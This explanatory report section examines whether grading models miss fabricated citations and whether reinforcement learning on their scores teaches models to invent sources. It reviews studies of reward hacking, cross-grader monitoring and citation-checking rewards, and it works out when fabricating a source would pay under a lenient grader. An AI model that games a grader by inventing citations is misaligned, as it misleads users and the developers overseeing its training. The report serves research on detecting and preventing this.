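A question-answering test in the same paper is closer to the problem of invented standards, because the grader saw the question and the answer but not the source. After the model revised its answers using the grader's reports, the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. It fell to 74% when the model was simply told to revise, so the bad reports had little measurable effect beyond the effect of revising. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same answers with the source, its feedback raised the share of correct answers by about 16 points.

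In a similar loop for citations, a fake that the grader misses would normally stay in the answer. Flagging a real citation as fake could do more damage, because a model told that SP 800-63B-4 doesn't exist might replace it with an invented document.

### Does training on grades produce more invented citations?

The revising models in that experiment didn't learn anything permanent. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a developer can use a grader's scores as the reward and adjust the model to earn higher ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each score as the answer's true quality plus the grader's biases and random noise. If exploiting the biases is easier than improving the answer, training can push the model to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

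When a grader catches few fakes, a model that doesn't know the real source can score higher by inventing one. Suppose an unnoticed fake earns one more point than no citation, and the grader catches 30% of fakes. Inventing a source then scores higher on average unless the grader deducts more than about 2.3 points for each fake it catches. Training would also favour the kinds of fake that the grader misses, so a catch rate measured before training would soon overstate the share of fakes it catches.

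Developers can look for this by grading the same answers with a second model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does so every 20 training steps, using a stronger grader from another model family, and treats a widening gap between the two graders' scores as a sign of reward hacking. Invented standards could escape this check if both graders accept them, because the gap wouldn't widen.

The most direct evidence on citations comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which compared 12 open-weight models at different stages of training. A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers then train it on example answers and on preferences between answers, and the last stage for most of these models is reinforcement learning. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated or misattributed citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to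 56.7% at the final stage.

Much of that rise could reflect more frequent citing. Only 5–21% of the base models' responses contained any citation, compared with 76–84% at the final stage. Most of the increase came during training on example answers, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. That timing is evidence against graders' rewards being the main cause in these models, though the later stages might have reinforced the habit.

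Asking for at least two citations raised the trained models' rate from 34% to 74% and lowered the base models' rate from 9% to under 1%. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect on the trained models, so length doesn't explain the whole increase. The models may just have been following the instruction to cite something.

The study also included a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It scored the trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A grader that gave credit for citations without checking them would therefore reward these models for citing more, a habit that produces many fakes.

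One of the study's predictions failed. If rewards were driving the fabrications, they should have risen most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, but the rise was about the same as for well-known works. The study's answer to the question in its title is "possibly, but not proven", because it never changed the reward during training. A proper test would train copies of the same model with different graders, some of which check that the cited documents exist, and then count the invented citations.

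Some developers already use a reward with such a check. *DR Tulu*, a system that writes research reports from retrieved sources, gives each retrieved passage an identifier. One part of the reward described in *DR Tulu* (2025) is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved passage, so if a report cites three and one is invented, that part is two-thirds. A grader then judges whether the matching passages support the claims. For standards, a developer could check citations against the issuer's register, but the model would learn to avoid real documents that are missing from the register.
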